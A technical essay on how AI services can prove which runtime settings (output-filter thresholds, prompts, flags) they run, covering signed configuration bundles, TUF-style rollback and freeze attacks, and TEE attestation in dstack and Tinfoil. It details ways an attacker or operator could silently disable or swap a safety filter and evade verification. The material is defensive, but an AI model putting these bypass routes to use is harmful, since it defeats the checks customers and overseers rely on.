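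SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation that an organization authorizes for explicitly defined contexts. No one person can be allowed to influence the robot's identity or code. An organization may permanently exempt such a robot from two-person review, and SLSA's examples are migration tools and Dependabot, which proposes updates to software libraries. The exemption works less well for AI agents, which can propose almost any change. A Statsig plugin already lets OpenAI's Codex edit flags on request.

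An AI agent is hard to fit into this category. Anyone who writes a support ticket that the agent reads may be able to influence what it does, and its instructions and choice of model may themselves be dynamic settings. SLSA's guidance on robots is also inconsistent. Its threat analysis recommends two-person review even for changes that robots write, because an attacker might compromise the robot.

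The stricter rule suits agents better. Since SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, an agent's proposal would need two human reviewers. If an engineer asks an agent to raise a threshold and then approves the result, only one person has considered the change. The record should therefore name the agent and the engineer separately, along with the agent's model version and a digest of its instructions. If the agent used the engineer's account, the record would show an ordinary manual edit.

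### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Records have little effect unless a system rejects changes that lack them. Google has such a check, called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), for Borg, the system that runs its software across clusters of machines. Google (2019) described BAB as a way to stop employees from misusing access to user data and said it covered configuration as well as software.

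Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a system (BAB) in which every service has a policy, and changing that policy requires code review. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller queries BAB to check whether the job satisfies the policy. If it doesn't, the controller normally won't start the job or issue the certificate it would need to identify itself to other services.

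By default, BAB must be able to trace a container image back to code that engineers submitted to a specified place in Google's repository. Configuration supplied during deployment must go through the same review and submission as code. Google specifically includes command-line flag values, so an engineer acting alone can't ordinarily relaunch a reviewed program with its filter switched off.

In its description of BAB, Google makes no such claim about rules that a job fetches after it has started. BAB rechecks running jobs at least once a day to find any that no longer conform to their policies. Even if that check covered fetched settings, it could miss a flag that someone switched off for an hour. BAB's use of certificates might help more. If only the publishing service's identity could write to the settings store, and BAB allowed only reviewed code to run under that identity, an engineer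 could not write to the store directly.

In an emergency, a developer can override BAB's check by giving a justification. BAB then logs the job with a reference to the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Services without access to sensitive data may have weaker policies. Where human review before deployment is impractical, Google uses alternative controls, which it does not specify. One of its two examples of such cases is the iterative development of machine learning code, so BAB's ordinary rules may not cover some of the work most relevant to AI services.

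Google later contributed BAB's key concepts to SLSA, but SLSA's levels contain no equivalent of the rule about deployment flags.

Outsiders can verify very little about either company's controls. Google shares its data on BAB conformance only internally. Meta's engineers have described Configerator in papers and talks, but readers can't use those to check whether anyone reviewed a particular change.

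SLSA offers companies with private code a partial solution called a verification summary attestation, a signed statement of which artifact someone checked, against which policy and with what result, without the underlying details. An AI company could use one to tell customers that the bundle with digest `9f3c…` met its two-person review policy, while keeping the threshold secret. Customers would have to trust whoever issued the summary, so an outside auditor's would be more convincing than the company's own. Customers would also need separate evidence that the servers had loaded that bundle.

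Publishing the bundle's digest can reveal a secret setting. If a customer knows everything in the bundle except a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, set to two decimal places, they can hash the bundle with each of the 101 possible values and see which digest matches. Adding a long random value to the bundle, and keeping it secret, prevents this.

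## How does a signed configuration bundle work?

To send a configuration bundle safely to many servers, a publishing service signs a short statement about the bundle and sends them together. Each server checks both before using any of the settings. These checks must run automatically within moments of the bundle's arrival, whereas provenance helps people investigate a change afterwards.

An encrypted connection does not replace the signature. Encryption protects the settings between one machine and the next, but an intruder who takes over the machine that distributes them can still send altered settings to the servers over that connection. Vehent (2018), in *Protecting Firefox Data with Content Signatures*, gave this risk as one of two reasons why Mozilla signs data it sends to Firefox. The other was that intermediaries can alter data in transit.

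### From settings to signed bytes

A signature covers exact bytes, but programs can write the same settings as different bytes. In JSON, a common text format for data, `{"a":1,"b":2}` and `{"b":2,"a":1}` mean the same thing but have different digests. If the publisher and the server each produce the bytes themselves, they need a canonical form, a single agreed way to write any given set of settings. One example is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme from the IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), which sorts the fields and fixes how to write each value.

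Small differences in how two programs format the same data are enough to make signature verification fail. Mozilla found valid settings failing verification because its server wrote a number as `2.942e-06` while Firefox wrote it as `0.000002942`.

It is simpler for the publisher to write the settings once, sign those exact bytes, and send them unchanged. The server can then check the signature before parsing the bytes into structured data. If it parsed them first, an attacker could send data that exploits bugs in the parser. A canonical form is still useful on the publisher's side because it lets anyone who has the settings recompute the digest.

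The publisher hashes the file and puts the digest in a statement like this one, with invented values:

| Field | Sample value | What the server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Settings digest | `d2e8…` | The file it received has this digest |
| Version | 42 | It has not already accepted a higher version |
| Target service | `chat-api`, production | It belongs to this service |
| Expiry | 6 October 2026, 20:20 UTC | This time has not passed |
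| Compatible code | Image digests `77b0…` and `a19d…` | Its own image is on the list |

The last field is there because different builds can interpret the same value differently, as builds of Claude Code did with a timeout of `1e6`. The sample lists two images because old and new code run at the same time during a gradual release.

When a bundle arrives, the server should work in this order:

1. Download the statement and the file, and stop if either exceeds a size limit.
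2. Check the signature on the statement's raw bytes, using a public key built into the server's image.
3. Parse the statement and check the version, target, expiry and code digests.
4. Hash the settings file and compare the result with the digest in the statement.
5. Parse the settings and check that each value has an allowed type and range.
6. Switch to the complete new set in one step.

If any check fails, the server keeps its current settings and raises an alarm. The size limit prevents an attacker from filling the disk with an endless file. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a format for distributing programming tools, caps its smallest signed files at 64 KiB and applies the cap before parsing. The public key belongs in the image so that the build attestation covers it. If the server read the key from an ordinary settings file, anyone who could edit that file could substitute their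 own key.

To make the final switch, the program builds the new settings in memory and then changes a single pointer from the old set to the new one. Each request should read the pointer once, at its start. Otherwise a request running during the switch could take its filter threshold from version 41 and its list of permitted tools from version 42.

### Why one signature should cover every flag

Signing each flag separately would permit combinations that nobody approved. Suppose a service has two filters. Last week the first was loose and the second was on. This week the team made the first strict and turned the second off. Both configurations are safe. But an attacker who collects the signed flags from both weeks can combine last week's loose first filter with this week's disabled second one, and both signatures will be valid.

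The number of such combinations grows quickly. If engineers change ten flags one after another, the service passes through 11 approved sets of values. Someone who holds the old and new signed values of all ten flags can assemble 1,024 (2¹⁰) sets.

Mozilla has used both designs. According to Mozilla's *ADR 0002*, its Normandy system signs each recipe (an instruction to the browser) individually, while its Remote Settings system signs a whole collection as a single object. According to Mozilla's *ADR 0001*, individual signatures let a server send only a subset of the recipes and can keep one bad signature from invalidating the others. Those are good reasons to sign items individually when they are independent, but an AI service's filters, prompts and model choices usually depend on each other.

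A service can sign the whole bundle and still send only the settings that changed. Remote Settings does this for Firefox, which merges the changed records with its local copy and checks the signature against the merged result.

### Replaying old settings

A signature stays valid after the settings it covers go out of date. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for securing software updates, names the attacks that exploit this. Its development began in 2009 and drew on research that found security flaws in all popular Linux package managers. TUF doesn't interpret the files it delivers, so it can protect settings as well as software. Its threat model is an attacker who can answer a client's requests, for instance by taking over a distribution server, but may not hold a signing key.

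In a rollback attack, the attacker delivers an older bundle. Suppose version 41 contains the blocking threshold of 0.95 from the earlier example. The publisher signs it at 14:20 UTC on 5 October 2026, and it expires after 24 hours. The filter lets too much through, so at 20:20 the team publishes version 42, which restores the threshold to 0.80. At 21:00 an attacker takes over the distribution server and starts serving version 41 again.

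Server A has already stored version 42, so it refuses version 41. Server B started at 21:00 to handle extra traffic and has an empty disk. Version 41 has a genuine signature, the right target, a compatible image and more than 17 hours left before it expires, so B accepts it and runs the loose filter until 14:20 the next day.

TUF has the same limitation, because its rollback check compares a new file with the trusted copy that the client already holds, "if any". This gap is minor for a desktop computer, but cloud services constantly add and replace servers, often with blank disks, so it is common for a server to start without a trusted copy. The check is also easy to get wrong. Cybersecurity Help reported that TUF's Go implementation once let attackers force clients to install older software.

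A minimum version number built into the image gives some protection against replay. If engineers build B's image after version 42 comes out and set the minimum to 42, B rejects version 41. B still has no protection against replay of versions newer than its image. Similarly, Mozilla packages copies of some collections with Firefox, which normally loads the packaged copy if its local data is older.

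Engineers sometimes want old settings back for good reasons. They can publish the old values as version 43, which every server will accept.

### What a shorter expiry costs

An attacker can also withhold version 42 and keep serving version 41 to a server that already has version 41. TUF calls this an indefinite freeze attack. The version check can't detect it, because the server never receives a higher version number. Only the expiry limits how long the attack can last.

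Let E be the expiry period and R the interval at which the publisher signs a new statement for the current version, with a later expiry. When the team replaces a version, the latest statement for it is between 0 and R old. An attacker can therefore keep using that version for at least E − R and at most E. In the example, the publisher signed version 41 only once, six hours before replacing it, so the attacker had 24 − 6 = 18 hours. The same limits apply whether the attacker freezes an old server or deceives a fresh one.

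The drawback appears when the signing service fails. If servers poll every P minutes, a server's statement may already be R + P old when an outage begins, so its settings could expire after only E − R − P. The table assumes polling every minute. Its last column shows the approximate downtime from a 30-minute outage and from a four-hour outage, if servers stop work when their settings expire.

| Expiry period (E) | New statement every (R) | Longest exposure | Outage that servers can survive | Downtime from the two outages |
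|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | About 6 days | None |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | About 23 hours | None |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 49 minutes | 3 hours 11 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 hours 24 minutes |

The longest exposure and the survivable outage differ only by R + P, so a team can't combine a short exposure with a long survivable outage. Instead of stopping at expiry, a server could fall back to strict settings built into its image. The service would then stay available during an outage but behave more cautiously. TUF forbids clients to trust expired files but leaves the response to the application. If a server keeps using the expired bundle, an outage does no harm, but a freeze can last indefinitely.

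*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, describes these regular fresh signatures, or heartbeats, as TUF's most controversial part and the threat they address as fairly narrow. That view is reasonable for ordinary software updates, but the threat is more serious for runtime settings, because teams rely on them to turn things off in an emergency and an attacker can block that change without a key.

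Expiry also depends on the server's clock. Anyone who can set the clock back can make an expired bundle appear valid, and a TEE often has to get the time from the host it is supposed to distrust. A nonce avoids this problem. In an update protocol from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, the client includes a nonce in its request and the update server's signature covers it, so the client rejects a recorded response to an earlier request. But the update server then has to sign every response separately, with a key that is always online.

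### Mixed parts and wrong destinations

Signing each bundle as a whole prevents an attacker from mixing settings from different versions of it, but a large service may load several bundles from different teams. An attacker could then pair version 41 of one bundle with version 17 of another, even if those versions were never current at the same time. TUF calls this a mix-and-match attack and prevents it with another signed file, called a snapshot, that lists the current version of every bundle.

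Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine that many companies use for authorization rules, can load several bundles at once. OPA's *Bundles* says that their loading order is not guaranteed and recommends combining settings centrally where possible. Each bundle can have its own signature, but OPA's documented format has no signed list of which versions belong together.

An attacker can also send a current, genuine bundle to the wrong service. For example, a team may switch a filter off on its test servers, and the production servers would accept that bundle if they checked only the signature. Including the intended service in the signed statement prevents this. OPA has an optional `scope` value for this, which must exactly match the value configured on the receiver. Mozilla puts the restriction in the signing certificate, a signed document that ties a key to a name. According to Mozilla's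 *Content Signature*, each part of Firefox that uses these signatures accepts only certificates with the name it expects.

### Stolen keys and separated roles

None of these fields helps if a thief has the key, because the thief can fill them in correctly. TUF limits the damage by dividing the work among four roles with separate keys. The last column below assumes that the thief also controls distribution.

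| Role | What it signs | Where TUF recommends keeping the key | What a thief with only this role's keys can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role | Offline | Replace all the other keys and take over completely |
| Targets | The digests and sizes of the files | Offline | Nothing until the snapshot and timestamp roles also sign |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets file | Offline | Nothing until the timestamp role also signs |
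| Timestamp | The digest and version of the current snapshot | Online | Prolong a freeze until the old snapshot expires |

A client checks the root file, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets files, and only then downloads the settings. Each role can require signatures from several keys, so an attacker who steals one root key may gain nothing. Separating the roles also makes short expiry periods practical, because an automated service can sign a new timestamp every few minutes while the people who hold the targets keys sign only when the settings change.

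To replace root keys, the repository publishes a new root file signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. Its version number must be exactly one higher than the previous file's. A client that has been offline for a year downloads every intermediate root file and checks each against its predecessor. If thieves obtain enough root keys, this method no longer works, and safe recovery is nearly impossible according to TUF's specification.

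A thief could also abuse the version check by signing version 2,000,000,000. Servers that accept it will reject the team's real version 43 as a rollback. This is known in TUF as a fast-forward attack. When the root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, which removes the inflated version numbers.

TUF does not fit dynamic configuration perfectly. It prohibits online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. A publishing service that signs automatically, like the one described earlier for provenance, breaks this rule, but at a company like Meta, settings change far too often for anyone to fetch an offline key from a safe each time.

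TUF's delegation feature offers a compromise by letting the targets role trust another key for certain file paths only. A team could let an online key sign anything under `experiments/` while keeping `safety/` under offline keys held by two people. An attacker who broke into the publishing service could then change experiments but not the output filter, provided no experiment can override a safety setting. However, even ordinary changes to the filter would have to wait for both people.

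### Chrome's experiment seed

Chrome receives its experiments in a file called a variations seed. According to source code from Chromium (2014), a signature covers the seed's serialized bytes, and the browser checks it with a single public key written into the program. A build attestation for Chrome would therefore cover the key, but replacing the key would require a new build. The matching private key belongs to Google's variations server, and the code doesn't show how Google stores it.

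According to Svitkine's *Enforce variations signature verification*, Chrome doesn't store a newly received seed that fails its signature check, and at start-up it discards a stored seed that fails. Chrome also keeps a second copy, the safe seed, and checks its signature before saving it. When Chrome tests whether an experiment's dates apply, it uses the later of the seed's date and its own build date, so an old seed can't make the browser act as though the date were earlier than its build date.

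Chromium once turned off signature verification on phones because it added about 15 milliseconds to start-up, compared with a couple of milliseconds on desktop computers. According to Chromium's later test code, verification is now enabled outside tests. A large AI model takes far longer than 15 milliseconds to load, so speed is a poor reason for an AI server to skip the check.

### Firefox's Remote Settings

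In Remote Settings, the signature covers a collection's records, sorted by identifier, and the time of the collection's last change. Mozilla adds a fixed prefix to this data before signing it, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for another kind of data. A separate signing service called Autograph holds the private keys. Firefox holds only the digest of a root certificate. Autograph automatically generates new certificates under that root, so Mozilla can replace a signing key without releasing a new version of the browser.

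Firefox polls for changes every 24 hours and also responds to push notifications, according to Mozilla's *Remote Settings*. If the server offers data older than Firefox's local copy, Firefox ignores it unless the local copy fails verification. In that case, Firefox imports the older data, since stale settings are better than altered ones. The signed bytes have no expiry field, so something else, such as the lifetime of the certificates, has to limit a freeze.

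Unlike the sequence recommended above, Firefox writes the changes to its database first and verifies them there. If verification fails, it downloads the whole collection again. If that fails too, it restores the previous data if they were valid, or else the packaged copy. A collection with no packaged copy can end up empty. leplatrem warned in *Prevent leaving the local DB in empty state after signature verification failure* that this could remove users from experiments. The effect would be worse for a blocklist, which would block nothing if it were empty.

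Failures of this kind also happen without an attacker. In May 2020, Mozilla saw a spike in signature errors after an update that changed 562 records, created 83 and deleted two. Few browsers reported a second failure, so most apparently recovered by downloading everything again.

By default, Firefox doesn't recheck signatures when it reads settings from its database. Developers can request a check on each read, which slows reads. Without that check, a program that can write to the database can change the settings after they have passed verification. A server would have the same weakness if it verified a bundle, saved it to disk and later reloaded it without checking it again.

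### Open Policy Agent's bundles

An OPA bundle is a compressed archive of rules and data. A signed bundle also contains a file that lists the digest of every other file, with a signature over the list. Whoever builds the bundle signs it with a private key, and the operator gives OPA the public key separately. If a check fails, OPA reports the failure and keeps its existing bundle, which is safer than ending up with empty settings. If OPA is loading its first bundle, it has no earlier rules to keep.

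OPA ignores the signing time when verifying a bundle, and its documented checks include neither an expiry nor a comparison of version numbers, so an old bundle with a valid signature would pass. OPA also parses JSON files before hashing them so that spacing doesn't affect the digest, but this exposes the parser to unchecked data. The permitted hash functions still include MD5 and SHA-1, for which it is possible to construct two different files with the same digest. An attacker could get one file approved and then deliver the other.

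OPA can receive small patches, called delta bundles, instead of a whole bundle for every change. A patch with an empty list of operations deletes all the data in OPA's memory. OPA doesn't support signatures on delta bundles, so a team that wants signatures has to send complete bundles or write its own extension.

### What an outsider cannot learn from the signature

These checks protect a server from outsiders who want to give it the wrong settings. A customer of an AI service may worry more about the operator, who holds the signing keys and runs the servers.

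Suppose an AI company gives a customer bundle 42 and its signed statement. The customer can confirm that the company signed those settings for `chat-api`. But the server answering the customer's questions may still have version 41, or may have rejected version 42 because of a fault. OPA reports failed activations to its operator, not to the operator's customers.

The server may not be checking signatures. Chromium's code accepts an unsigned seed if someone starts the browser with a particular testing option. A server with a similar option could load unsigned settings while running the reviewed image, so an attestation would need to cover the launch options as well as the code.

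The company could also sign two different bundles and number both 42. One might have the output filter on and go to most servers, while the other had it off and went to the servers for a single customer. Both signatures would be valid, and every server would pass every check in this section. Customers could discover the difference by comparing digests, but few have a way to do that. A transparency log would expose the second version 42, but only if the servers refused bundles missing from the log.

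## How can a running server prove which settings it has loaded?

A server can prove which settings it has loaded by having its processor sign a digest of them as part of a remote attestation. The signed report can hold that digest in any of three places, which differ mainly in how well they reflect later changes to the settings.

| Place for the digest | Who writes it, and when | Effect of a hot reload | What the verifier needs besides the report |
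|---|---|---|---|
| Launch field | The host, before the server starts | None, so the report keeps showing the old digest | The expected digest |
| Runtime register | Measured software, each time it loads settings | The value changes and cannot change back | A log of everything the software has loaded |
| Report data | Measured software, each time it requests a report | The next report shows the new digest | The other values hashed together with the digest |

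### Fixing the settings at launch

Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside TEEs, puts the configuration file's digest on the kernel command line, the start-up options that the host passes to the operating system. According to Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, a program inside the TEE checks during start-up that the file on disk has this digest. If the host swaps the file, the check fails. If the host also changes the digest on the command line, the file passes, but the launch measurement no longer matches the value clients expect.

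As with settings built into the image, verifiers must then accept a new launch measurement after every edit. AMD and Intel processors also have a separate field that avoids this, called HOST_DATA on AMD's SEV-SNP (32 bytes) and MRCONFIGID on Intel's TDX (48 bytes). The hypervisor, the host program that creates virtual machines, supplies the value at launch. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that AMD's security processor copies HOST_DATA into the report without interpreting it.

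Letting the untrusted host write this field works because both the software inside and the verifier check it. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in TEEs, uses the field for initdata, which Red Hat (2026) describes as a way to add measured start-up configuration. Initdata packages files such as the policy on what the host may ask the machine to do and the settings of the program that fetches container images. Red Hat recommends hashing initdata with the algorithm whose output fits the processor's field, SHA-256 for AMD and SHA-384 for Intel.

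Edgeless Systems describes how Contrast, its software for confidential containers, protects a policy this way. The host starts the machine with the policy's digest in the launch field, then hands over the policy. An agent inside the machine hashes the policy it receives and compares the hash with the field. Later, a separate coordinator checks the field against a list of permitted policies. If the host writes the right digest but delivers an altered policy, the agent's check fails. If the host writes the altered policy's digest instead, the agent accepts the policy, but the coordinator rejects the digest because it doesn't match any permitted policy.

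A field set at launch cannot record settings that are reloaded while the server is running. *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026), a guide from Phala, which develops the open-source TEE system dstack, notes that software inside the machine cannot modify MRCONFIGID. Every change to the recorded settings therefore needs a new launch. This suits settings that a process reads only at start-up, but not a filter that a team may need to tighten within seconds.

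The field can instead hold the digest of a policy for accepting later settings. The FOSDEM talk *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* concludes that measuring a policy in place of each event is "maybe not fully adequate". For dynamic configuration, the weakness is that the verifier learns which bundles a server may load, which could be thousands, but not which one it has loaded.

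### Adding each reload to a register

A runtime register can record changes after launch. TDX has four of them, and a TPM (Trusted Platform Module, a security chip or software that imitates one) has a similar set. Software cannot write a chosen value into such a register. It can only extend the register, which means hashing the old value together with a new digest:

R_new = H(R_old || d)

Here H is the hash function (SHA-384 in TDX), d is the digest of the new settings, and || joins two values end to end. The table applies the rule to the two bundles from the earlier example, with invented and shortened values.

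| Time | Event | Digest added | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The server finishes starting | | R₀ = `5e08…` |
| 14:20 | It loads version 41 (threshold 0.95) | d₄₁ = `9f3c…` | R₁ = `c3d9…` |
| 20:20 | It loads version 42 (threshold 0.80) | d₄₂ = `d2e8…` | R₂ = `17aa…` |

The register's last value is R₂ = H(H(R₀ || d₄₁) || d₄₂). Loading the same bundles in the opposite order would give a different value, H(H(R₀ || d₄₂) || d₄₁). The order matters to a client because the last bundle loaded is the one in force, so the filter is strict if that bundle is version 42 and loose if it is version 41.

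If engineers now reload the exact bytes of version 41, the register becomes H(R₂ || d₄₁), which doesn't equal R₁. To get back to R₁, they would have to find a d such that H(R₂ || d) = R₁, which would take about 2³⁸⁴ guesses with SHA-384. An operator who switches a filter off for ten minutes therefore can't erase the change from the register without restarting the machine. A restart begins a new record, so a verifier sees only the history since the last start.

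The register value is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the whole history. A server that started at 21:00 and loaded only version 42 has the same settings as the server in the table but a different register value. A server on version 100 that may have missed any of the first 99 versions has 2⁹⁹ possible histories, about 6 × 10²⁹, and no verifier can keep a list of that many acceptable values.

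The server therefore sends an event log that lists every digest it has added. The verifier starts from the register's known initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry in order, and compares the result with the register value that the processor signed. If they match, nobody has altered, removed or reordered an entry, and the verifier can read the current settings from the end of the log. If they differ, the verifier should trust nothing in the log.

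Linux has a feature of this kind called the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which records digests of files as programs open or run them. In a sample policy in Intel's *Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)* (2024), the verifier uses only the most recent entry for each file. Intel notes that the log records only changes, so running the same unmodified program repeatedly produces a single entry. A log for settings also needs a new entry whenever a file returns to earlier contents. If the software skipped any digest it had already logged, and a server loaded versions 41, 42 and then 41 again, the log would show only 41 and 42. The verifier would then wrongly conclude that version 42's strict threshold still applied.

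The Linux feature measures only what its policy selects, which in Intel's example is the programs run by one user. A flag library that receives its rules over the network and keeps them in memory has no file for Linux to measure, so the library would have to extend the register itself.

Frequent changes make the log unwieldy. At one change per second and 100 bytes per entry, a client connecting at the end of the day would have to download 86,400 entries, or 8.6 megabytes, before its first request. Some TEEs have no runtime registers, according to the FOSDEM talk.

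### Naming the current settings in each report

In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) decided against using registers for state that changes often. They worked with pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes starts and stops together. Adding every pod to a register would have kept changing the register's value, forced verifiers to obtain the complete history, and made the log grow without limit.

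A running server can include evidence of its settings in the report data, a 64-byte field that software fills in when it requests an attestation report. The processor signs this field together with the launch measurement and the registers. Phala lists a hash of an application's configuration among the field's common uses.

Yang and colleagues built dstack-capsule, a system in which many pods share one TDX machine. During setup, an agent program records its configuration and public key in a runtime register. The agent then permanently stops extending that register and rejects any new pod that requests special privileges. To identify itself after that, a pod requests a report from the agent, which puts a hash of the pod's identity and specification in the report data. The agent gets the calling pod's identity from the operating system, so a pod can't impersonate another. When the team deployed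 20 pods, the register did not change. A report took about 24 milliseconds, including about 7 for the hardware.

The specification in that hash includes the pod's environment variables and start-up commands. It doesn't include rules that the pod fetches later from a flag service, so dstack-capsule alone would not detect the disabled filter on server B in the first section. A measured settings loader could use the same method to cover them, by filling the field with:

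report data = H(nonce || connection key || version || settings digest)

The nonce comes from the client, and the connection key is the public key of the encrypted connection. If the report didn't cover that key, an operator could show the client a report from a correctly configured server while another server answered the questions. A nonce and two digests of 32 bytes each would already take up 96 bytes, so the loader hashes all the values together and sends them separately alongside the report. The client recomputes the hash from those values and compares it with the one in the report.

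At 21:00, a server that has run version 42 since it started and one that used the loose threshold all afternoon would both report version 42. That is enough for a client about to send a question, and it requires no log. An auditor investigating an answer from 16:00 could not tell from the report which settings were loaded then, but could identify the earlier bundle from a register and its log.

Registers also withstand a later break-in better than report data does. An intruder who takes over the loader at 21:00 can name any bundle in the reports it requests from then on. They can also stop adding entries to the register, but can't remove the ones already there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design depends on the agent's honesty, although the register establishes which agent the machine started with. A service could reasonably use report data for the current bundle and a register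 for the few safety settings whose history matters, which would keep the log short.

### What dstack's configuration digest covers

dstack runs ordinary containers inside a TDX virtual machine. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) describes how two consultants examined it over about three weeks. The host is untrusted, but it passes five configuration files to the machine through a shared folder. The table shows what each contained and whether dstack added it to the runtime register at the time of the audit.

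| File | Contents | In the register? |
|---|---|---|
| `app-compose.json` | Containers to run, a start-up script, names of permitted environment variables | Yes |
| `.instance-info` | Identifiers of the application and this copy of it | Yes |
| `.sys-config.json` | Addresses of key servers, gateways and the image registry | No |
| `.user-config` | The application's own settings | No |
| `.encrypted-env` | Values of the environment variables | No |

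The configuration digest, called the compose-hash, is the SHA-256 digest of `app-compose.json`. Measured software computes it during start-up and adds it to the register before requesting the keys that unlock the machine's disk. If the host has set MRCONFIGID, start-up fails unless the compose-hash matches it.

Phala's 2026 guide shows why a register value is hard to predict. By then, dstack was adding ten events to the register during start-up, including one that identified the key server that answered. A machine may reach a different key server each time it starts, so the register can change even when the configuration has not. Phala now recommends MRCONFIGID for checking an application's identity and the register for auditing a particular start. When a machine uses a key server, MRCONFIGID holds a format byte, a 32-byte hash of the compose-hash and related identifiers, and 15 zero bytes.

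Phala's guide specifies the Keccak-256 hash function, but its sample code calls SHA3-256, which pads its input differently and so produces a different hash. A verifier that used the wrong function would reject every genuine server.

Because of the omissions that zkSecurity found, a host could change some feature flags without changing any measurement. dstack encrypts environment variables to keep them secret, but anyone can obtain the public key and encrypt replacement values. `app-compose.json` limits which variables the host can set, but if its list included one called `OUTPUT_FILTER`, the host could turn the filter off. zkSecurity recommended authenticating the values. Phala expanded its documentation and said it planned to add built-in authentication.

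zkSecurity gave the two unmeasured configuration files a severity of "low" and recommended adding them to the register. Phala replied with documentation explaining why it considered this unnecessary. For an AI service that kept its system prompt or classifier threshold in `.user-config`, the omission would be serious. Such a service could hash the file itself and put the digest in the report data, since dstack lets applications request their own reports.

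A digest can also cover a name without covering what the name refers to. At the time of the audit, `app-compose.json` could identify a container image by a tag such as `latest`, and whoever controlled the registry could attach that tag to a new image. The compose-hash would stay the same because the file still contained the same tag. Phala now tells users to name images by digest, because otherwise the compose-hash "would be meaningless".

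In dstack's default test setup, the compose-hash covered the start-up script, but the key server released an application's keys without checking that hash. A malicious host could therefore add a script that read the application's secrets, even though the register would correctly record the change.

Applications can add their own events to the same register, so a malicious application could try to add a second compose-hash entry containing the digest of a harmless configuration. A verifier that used Intel's rule of trusting the latest entry might accept it. The verification library *shade-attestation 0.2.0* requires exactly one compose-hash event. That rule is right for a file that never changes after start-up, but hot-reloaded settings normally produce several entries, so only the loader should be able to add entries of that type.

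According to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, the configuration file must name every container image by digest and can include the values of environment variables. But a customer can also list a variable by name only, in which case its value comes from a separate set of variables stored for each instance. Tinfoil gives `FEATURE_FLAG` as an example. The measured file then shows that the flag exists, but apparently not whether it is on. Writing the value into the file includes it in the measurement, but each change then requires a new release.

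### Other ways into the server

A report that names bundle 42 proves little if settings can also bypass the measured loader. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reported this problem in WhatsApp's private AI service, which loaded environment variables after the measurement.

A cluster administrator who can run commands inside a pod might edit a setting after the loader has hashed it. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells operators of confidential containers to replace the default permissive policy and, at a minimum, disable the request that allows such commands. zkSecurity found a similar tool in dstack's production image. If the host had managed to start the tool, it could have read and written any file in the machine. Phala removed the tool. An AI service that uses vLLM would also need to disable vLLM's commands for loading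 adapters into a running server, or route them through the measured loader.

### From the hashed bytes to the settings in use

Even if settings can enter the program by only one route, the program may use different bytes from the ones the loader hashed. Suppose the loader reads a settings file from a disk that the host controls, computes the digest, and then opens the file again to parse it. The host can replace the file between the two reads. The report will then contain the digest of the approved file while the program runs with the replacement. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

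dstack had a related weakness in the code that copied files from the shared folder. The host could replace a configuration file with a symbolic link, a pointer to another file, and make the machine copy its own memory into the configuration folder. zkSecurity warned that checking for a link before copying might not be enough, because the host could insert one just after the check. Phala fixed the problem.

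For small files, the loader can avoid the gap by reading the file once into the TEE's protected memory, then hashing and parsing that copy. Model weights are often too large for this. Tinfoil uses a Linux feature called dm-verity, which divides a disk into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the digests in groups until a single root digest remains. Tinfoil's configuration file contains the root digest. Linux checks each block against the root whenever the server reads it, so if the host alters a block after start-up, the next read of that block fails.

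A component may keep an old value after the reload, as some features of Claude Code do. For example, the loader could correctly report version 42 while a filter still uses the threshold from version 41. Neither the hardware nor the digest can reveal this mismatch, so code reviewers have to confirm that every component reads its values from the loader's current copy.

### When settings change during a session

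Clients usually check a server's attestation when they connect. dstack can put the report and its event log inside the certificate the server presents for an encrypted connection, so the client checks both together. In Tinfoil's system, the server creates its connection keys at start-up and the attestation report covers them. With this design, checking at connection is enough if settings can change only through a restart, because the restarted server has new keys that the client has to verify.

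Hot reload breaks that link because the server keeps using the same keys after its settings change. If an AI agent connects at 14:00 and works until 18:00, and the server loads a looser filter at 14:20, the agent's evidence is out of date for the last three hours and 40 minutes.

The client could request a new report every minute. With 10,000 open sessions, that would mean about 167 reports a second. At 7 milliseconds each, one second's reports would take 1.17 seconds to make, so a processor that made them one at a time couldn't keep up. The server could reduce the load by hashing many clients' nonces together and answering them all with a single report.

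To avoid requesting a hardware report each time, the loader could send a signed notice before the first answer under the new settings. In dstack-capsule, the runtime register includes the agent's public key, which links anything the agent signs to the hardware's evidence. A loader could sign its notices with the same kind of key. If the notice travels over the same encrypted connection as the answers, the host can cut the connection but can't remove the notice without being detected. Once the client receives the notice, it decides whether to continue.

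The loader could also create new connection keys at every reload and close the old connections, which would force each client to verify the server again. This would be tolerable with two changes a day, but with one change per second, no session would last long enough to be useful.

With Tinfoil, the client verifies a router, which runs in its own TEE, and the router verifies the model servers. The router repeats its check periodically and whenever a server's connection key changes. The router's measured program includes the mapping from model names to code repositories, so Tinfoil can't point a model name at a different repository without changing the router's measurement. But the router looks up the latest release of each model's repository, so two requests on one client connection can reach servers with different configurations, as long as both servers passed the router's check.

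### What the verifier must hold

A verifier needs the chip maker's root certificate to check the signature on a report, and a current list of revoked certificates. dstack's verification library did not consult such a list until zkSecurity pointed this out. The verifier also needs reference values for the firmware, the operating system and the settings loader, and a way to decide whether the settings digest is acceptable.

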